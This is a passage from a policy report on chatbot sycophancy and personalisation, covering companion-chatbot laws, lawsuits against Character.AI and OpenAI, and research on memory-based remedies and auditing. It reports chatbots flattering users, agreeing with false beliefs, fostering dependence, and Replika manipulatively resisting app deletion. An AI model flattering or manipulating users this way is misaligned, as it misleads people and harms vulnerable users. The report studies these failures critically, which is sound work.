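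Martin's sister also has rights over information about her. She could ask the company to correct a note that falsely calls her a thief, but she would first have to discover that the note exists, and the company would have to identify her in her brother's account without exposing the rest of his conversations.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children. It also mentioned risks to emotionally vulnerable adults.

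European consumer law could cover some practices that the AI Act misses. It forbids unfair commercial practices that are likely to distort an average consumer's decisions, even if they cause no significant harm. Krook notes that such decisions can include spending more time on a website. He describes how Replika sent a researcher blurred sexual images, encouraged her to subscribe to see them, and protested when she wanted to delete the app. This law applies more readily to apps that pressure users to stay than to a chatbot that flatters its user without trying to sell anything or prolong the conversation.

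### Companion laws in New York, California and China

American states have written laws for companion chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes California's law as a response to concerns about mental health and suicide. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table uses California's law as enacted in 2025 and the Chinese draft, which may differ from the final text.

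| Duty | EU AI Act | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users must know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Notice at the start, then every three hours | Prominent notice, and a reminder to pause after two hours |
| Crisis response | No specific duty | Published plan to prevent suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | Plan to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Staff take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
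| Minors | Ban on exploiting age where significant harm is likely | AI notice, three-hourly break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | No separate duty | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Emotional dependence | Covered only if all the conditions of Article 5 hold | No general duty | No general duty | No design aimed at causing dependence, and intervention when users show signs of it |

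New York's law defines an AI companion partly as a system that keeps information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged. A companion with no memory might therefore fall outside the law. Companies covered by the law must prepare for crises and remind users that they aren't talking to a human, but they don't have to limit the memory feature, let users inspect it or test how it affects the chatbot's advice.

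California similarly defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its rules focus on suicide, self-harm and children. The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out users' ages. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

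Neither law directly forbids a chatbot from agreeing with a user who is wrong, so Martin's chatbot could comply with both and still tell him every evening that his sister was a thief.

The Chinese draft goes much further on dependence. It would prohibit providers from designing chatbots to replace social interaction, and require them to give users a convenient way to leave a conversation. It would also require companies to get a user's separate consent before training models on their sensitive personal information. But providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, so a rule against one harm of personalisation would require more profiling. The duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact might save someone in immediate danger, but it could also discourage people from confiding suicidal thoughts.

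In October 2025, US senators introduced a bill that would ban AI companions for minors. The states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, have meanwhile relied on older, more general laws.

### Kentucky sues Character.AI

In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot. It alleges that Character Technologies broke consumer protection and privacy laws, among others, by exposing minors to sexual conversations and encouraging emotional attachment. Bloomberg Government reports that the complaint accuses the company of presenting the service as safe for children and failing to disclose that its characters could claim to be real when talking to them. If that is true, a clear disclosure might have helped some of those children.

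Kentucky is seeking civil penalties, the company's profits and a permanent court order. The order could matter most because it could change how the product works for everyone. The company's bankruptcy in October needn't end the case, because federal law generally lets states continue enforcing consumer protection law against a bankrupt company, although that permission doesn't necessarily extend to collecting money from it.

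Character Technologies had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats with its characters and introduce new age checks. These changes meet part of Kentucky's complaint if the checks work, but they leave the design unchanged for adults.

In December 2025, a month before the suit, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned of civil and criminal liability, but their letter didn't create a new legal duty. A state that wants to punish a company for sycophancy still has to show that the company broke an existing law.

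### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging in an 83-page complaint that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. The penalties could run into billions of dollars.

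On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and many identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main allegation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy when it was harmful. Examples of the alleged harm include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. The states also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to identify which users were children.

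The states argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. Sycophancy supports their case but is not a separate offence in it. OpenAI could answer that it made GPT-4o sycophantic by accident and withdrew the update. The states could reply that a company has reason to expect such accidents when it trains its models on users' approval and profits when users return.

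By focusing on what OpenAI told the public, the states avoid some of the difficulties injured users face. They don't need to show that ChatGPT is a product or that a particular reply caused a particular death. Misleading advertising also has much less First Amendment protection than a chatbot's answers might have. But if a court objected only to a company's advertising, the company could comply by making more modest claims and leave the chatbot as agreeable as before.

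OpenAI has denied responsibility in the private suit over Adam Raine's death. But in December 2025 it updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with principles for users aged 13 to 17. Like Character Technologies' changes, these principles protect teenagers more than adults.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even without a law specific to chatbots. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information. It asked how the companies tested for harm, how they made money from users' engagement and what they did with personal information from conversations. These questions address personalisation more directly than most of the state laws do. But the inquiry was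 a study, and the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

In a later and more adversarial investigation, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If the agency asked for internal tests, they could show whether a company knew that its memory feature made a chatbot more sycophantic. To prove deception, the FTC would still have to show a misleading claim or omission that mattered to consumers. To prove unfairness, it would have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

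## What limits on personalisation work, and who should set them?

Current laws barely regulate how closely a company may fit a chatbot to its user, so companies make most of these decisions, along with any users who change their settings.

### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments set the outer limits on personalisation, companies set narrower limits within those, and users decide the rest. Governments would rule out personalisation that produces severely harmful content, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Companies would restrict things that are legal but risky or disputed. For example, one company might let a chatbot adopt far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users would control things such as reading level, style and what the chatbot remembers.

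The personalisation a user can get is the overlap (∩) of three sets:

available personalisation = what the model can do ∩ what the law permits ∩ what the company permits.

Suppose a user tells her chatbot never to challenge her political views. In most democracies no law forbids the chatbot from complying, so the company decides whether it does. If she argues for lower taxes, the chatbot can help her develop the argument without volunteering the case against it, which is close to a choice of style. But if she thinks the election is on Thursday and it is on Tuesday, she could miss the vote if the chatbot doesn't correct her. A company could reasonably let the chatbot withhold counterarguments but not corrections of factual errors like this one, and tell her so.

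Kirk and colleagues' proposal gives the least guidance on the hardest cases. Severely harmful content is mostly illegal already, and few people object to users choosing a reading level. Sycophancy is usually legal but affects more than style, so the proposal leaves companies to set limits on it. Kirk and colleagues don't say what those limits should be, and they expect profit to be among the companies' motives in setting them.

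### Free choice, culture and distrust

One objection to any limit is that adults are free to choose a one-sided chatbot, just as they can read a single newspaper and avoid friends who argue with them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people only to prevent harm to others, would permit a good deal of personalisation. This is a strong defence of the political request, provided the user remembers making it, but a weaker one of a memory feature that makes a chatbot more agreeable without anyone asking for that. It also doesn't cover advice that harms somebody else, such as Martin's sister.

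A rule that chatbots must challenge their users could also impose one country's manners on everyone, since open contradiction is rude in some places. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their test of sycophancy is entirely in English and reflects English-language norms of directness. Their grader might fail a reply that readers elsewhere would recognise as polite disagreement. This is a good reason to let chatbots vary how they correct users, but not to let them skip the correction, because a mistake about a medicine is equally dangerous in every culture.

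Others distrust whoever would set the limits. A company may profit from flattery, and a government may call criticism of itself misinformation. The tiers help a little, because governments set only the outer limits and users can leave a company whose rules they dislike. A narrower rule would help more. A company could promise to give every user the same answers to factual questions without deciding whose politics are right. The model could still be wrong, but everyone would get the same error, so more people could notice it.

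### Changing what training rewards

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest two ways to make human ratings less likely to teach sycophancy. Companies could recruit a more representative group of raters. They could also check which kinds of claims raters prefer a chatbot to agree with, and give less weight to ratings that reward agreement with claims that need correcting.

The researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced ratings, so the benefit of rebalancing is unknown. The right adjustment would probably differ between datasets, because as the stakes rose from low to high, raters' lean towards agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

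There is more evidence on the criteria companies give to automated judges. In the experiment with a small Llama model, replacing a rubric that stressed a value such as supportiveness with a neutral one removed only about two points of inappropriate agreement out of 40. The researchers didn't test a rubric that rewards support but also requires correction, which is probably the rewrite a company would want most. Their results also don't show whether the less sycophantic models became less useful.

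### Giving the memory both sides

Changes to memory have produced larger gains. Bensal and colleagues tried three of them on Mem0, the most consistently sycophantic memory product in their tests:

- **A warning.** They told the model that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, and that it should answer as a neutral observer.
- **The chatbot's side.** They made Mem0 save information from the chatbot's messages as well as the user's.
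- **A summary.** They replaced the separate memories with a prose summary of what both sides had said, about a fifth as long as the conversation.

To see whether the system still remembered what it should, they also gave it 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral questions | Correct answers on the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
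| Mem0 unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning added | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Chatbot's side included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of memories | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries did best on all three measures, so a chatbot can be made less sycophantic without becoming forgetful. But on moral questions, the model was about twice as sycophantic with a summary as with the full conversation (6.1%). The summary method also could not replace outdated information, and Bensal and colleagues expect the summaries to get worse as conversations accumulate.

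The second method relabelled the chatbot's messages as the user's, so the memory often recorded one person with two conflicting views. Martin's profile might then show both that he considers his sister controlling and that he thinks she was only worried about their father. Bensal and colleagues think a version that keeps the two speakers apart would be better, but they didn't test one.

Switching memory off would avoid the problem altogether, but it would also lose some correct answers. When a model had first answered wrongly and the user's remembered opinion was correct, the model often switched to the right answer. With Mem0 or MemOS, this happened for about 87% of such moral questions and 38% to 40% of the scientific ones.

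### Filtering memories, or limiting what they can change

Ideally, a system would remove only the memories that mislead. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict when memories would turn a right answer into a wrong one, but they mostly predicted poorly. A likely reason, given by Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *MemAdapter*, is that a misleading memory may contain nothing false. When they gave a model only true and relevant memories, its accuracy on test questions fell from 96.0% to 77.3%.

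They illustrate this with a cardiologist. If she asks about a new treatment guideline, the chatbot can use technical language and skip the basics. If she prefers treatment A for a patient whose test results favour treatment B, her profession should affect how the chatbot explains the evidence but not which treatment it recommends.

The MemAdapter method tries to enforce that distinction in three steps. The model first generates various hypothetical tasks in which a memory might come up and notes what the memory could justify in each. It then uses those notes to determine what the memory may influence in the actual answer. Finally, it writes the answer and checks that each main point rests on a suitable source.

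On the PersistBench benchmark, this reduced the rate of sycophantic failures from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%, depending on the memory system. The improvement is large, but the model still failed more than half the time.

MemAdapter also made some chatbots worse at legitimate personalisation. Ning and colleagues measured this with *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. With GPT-5.6-sol, MemAdapter lowered the score for using memories to personalise an answer by 3.7 to 9 points on three of the five memory systems and raised it slightly on the other two.

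Much of the benefit may come from giving the model more time to think. With one of the memory systems, three-stage reflection alone raised another model's average accuracy on the same benchmark from 71.9% to 85.8%. The full method raised that model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to 90.5%. The company has to pay for the extra computation in both cases.

Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested five remedies in 40 combinations of model, memory system and method. Some remedies had the model check whether each memory was relevant, and others condensed the memories first. With GPT-4o mini, the most effective remedies improved scores on OP-Bench by up to 20% but lowered scores on a separate memory test by up to 8.5%. Those that kept the memory score stable improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. Every combination still scored well below the same chatbot without memory on OP-Bench. OP-Bench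 also penalises irrelevant and repetitive answers, so not all of these gains are reductions in sycophancy.

*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports a better result for factual questions. Adjusting the model while it was answering substantially improved factual accuracy and maintained personalised performance. A promise to keep facts the same for everyone therefore looks at least partly feasible technically. Such a promise would help less with Martin's quarrel, where the model has few facts beyond those he supplies.

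### Controls that users can see

The remedies above were tested on prepared questions, so the results don't show how they affect people. The best evidence from users about product features concerns memory. In the four-week British trial, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations fared no better or worse than the rest. The benchmarks suggest that a mode without memory may give less sycophantic advice, but the trial gives no reason to expect it to improve the average user's wellbeing.

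The controls for editing a chatbot's memory work only partly. Jarin and colleagues found that deletion was incomplete. Their audit used invented people, so it doesn't show whether real people would check what a chatbot remembers about them, or get better advice if they did.

Jain and colleagues propose making a chatbot's memory much more visible. The chatbot could keep the user's profile at the top of the screen, mark which details influenced each reply and let the user choose how much personalisation to allow. It could also compare its reply with one written without the user's history, and offer another perspective if the personalised reply was much more agreeable. They did not test any of these ideas.

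The case for break reminders, referrals and age limits rests more on what companies and legislators have announced than on research. Even the heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day, so people with similar habits would rarely see a reminder that appears every three hours, as California requires for minors. But the trial's participants were adults, and a reminder could matter more to a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night.

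OpenAI has reported better replies to users in distress, but it measured this by asking clinicians to rate the replies, which can't show whether users then contacted anyone. To judge Character Technologies' ban on open-ended chats for minors, researchers would need to know how many children get past the age checks and whether those who are blocked move to a service with weaker safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about wishes and interests

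OpenAI originally handled conflicts over a model's behaviour mainly by ranking instructions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an early version of this system, in which users could override most default behaviour but not the company's own rules. The *Model Spec* (2025) calls the ranking a chain of command, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI prefers it to having models judge for themselves what is good for society.

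OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, under which models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

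This lets the model consider other evidence of what a user values. If the user who never wants to be challenged on politics has also said that she cares about voting, correcting her mistake about the election date serves something she values. But the model then has to judge what she values, and it could be wrong.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also warns against paternalism and moralising.

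The two documents would probably lead to similar advice for Martin, who asked for support without lectures. A chatbot could leave out the lecture but still mention that it has heard only his side. Their starting points differ more. OpenAI begins with what the user intends and adds limits, while Anthropic gives the user's wellbeing a larger role from the start. Anthropic's approach protects users more against flattery but also gives a model more room to overrule them.

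Published principles are a poor guide to how a finished product behaves. Two months after Anthropic published its constitution, Bensal and colleagues still found Claude Sonnet 4.6 highly sycophantic on moral questions when Mem0 supplied it with the user's opinions.

### Would a company choose the less agreeable product?

A company that limits sycophancy may lose customers to one that doesn't. People in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment were more willing to return to the approving chatbot. Kirk and colleagues expected personalisation to become an important way for companies to stand out from competitors, and warned that companies could exploit users' dependence much as social media companies do.

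Yet studies and complaints show that users sometimes react badly to behaviour that companies might expect to profit from, including GPT-4o's flattery, a companion chatbot's guilt-inducing plea and covert political persuasion.

In these cases, people could tell that something was wrong. When they couldn't, as in the Claude conversations that apparently left users with a false belief, they gave above-average ratings. Competition may therefore discourage cloying flattery and pushy goodbyes, but it gives companies little reason to prevent mistakes that users never discover.

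Lawsuits give companies another reason to act, mainly where the harm is severe. For everyday sycophancy, a rule that applied to every company would have an advantage over voluntary limits, because no company would lose users by being the first to correct them.

### What an outside auditor could measure

An auditor could ask a chatbot the same question with no profile, with the user's profile and with a stranger's. If a factual answer changes only when the chatbot has the user's profile, the company has failed to keep the facts the same for everyone.

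*ConsistencyAI* (2025) is an early version of such a test. It compares the factual answers a model gives to different invented users, and measures ordinary variation by repeating questions for the same user. Most models' answers varied more between users than between repeats. Many models named the same people and organisations but changed the emphasis and the selection of facts, so an auditor would still have to judge whether the change was misleading.

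An average failure rate could hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot fails on half of the questions from a vulnerable 2% of users and on 1% of the questions from everyone else. If everyone asks equally many questions, the overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02.

An auditor should publish results for different kinds of user, including people who show signs of dependence or delusion, because an overall rate of 2% might look acceptable even if the rate in one of these groups is much higher.

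The audit also has to measure usefulness. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) argues that tests of memory filters should measure both safety and how much of the value of personalisation survives. Otherwise a company could pass by making its chatbot forget everything. Auditors should also count needless objections, so that an argumentative chatbot doesn't pass.

Auditors would need more access than researchers usually have. Jain and colleagues couldn't study the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, because companies don't offer those features through the interface outside programmers use. A company could give auditors test accounts for invented users, with a record of which memories the system supplied for each reply. That would let auditors trace a bad answer to its cause without reading real people's conversations.

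Somebody would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. A company can choose a rate it already meets, so a regulator should set it, at least for factual questions about health, law and voting. People who distrust governments as judges of truth would have less to fear from such a rule, because the regulator would limit how much an answer may vary between users without dictating the answer.
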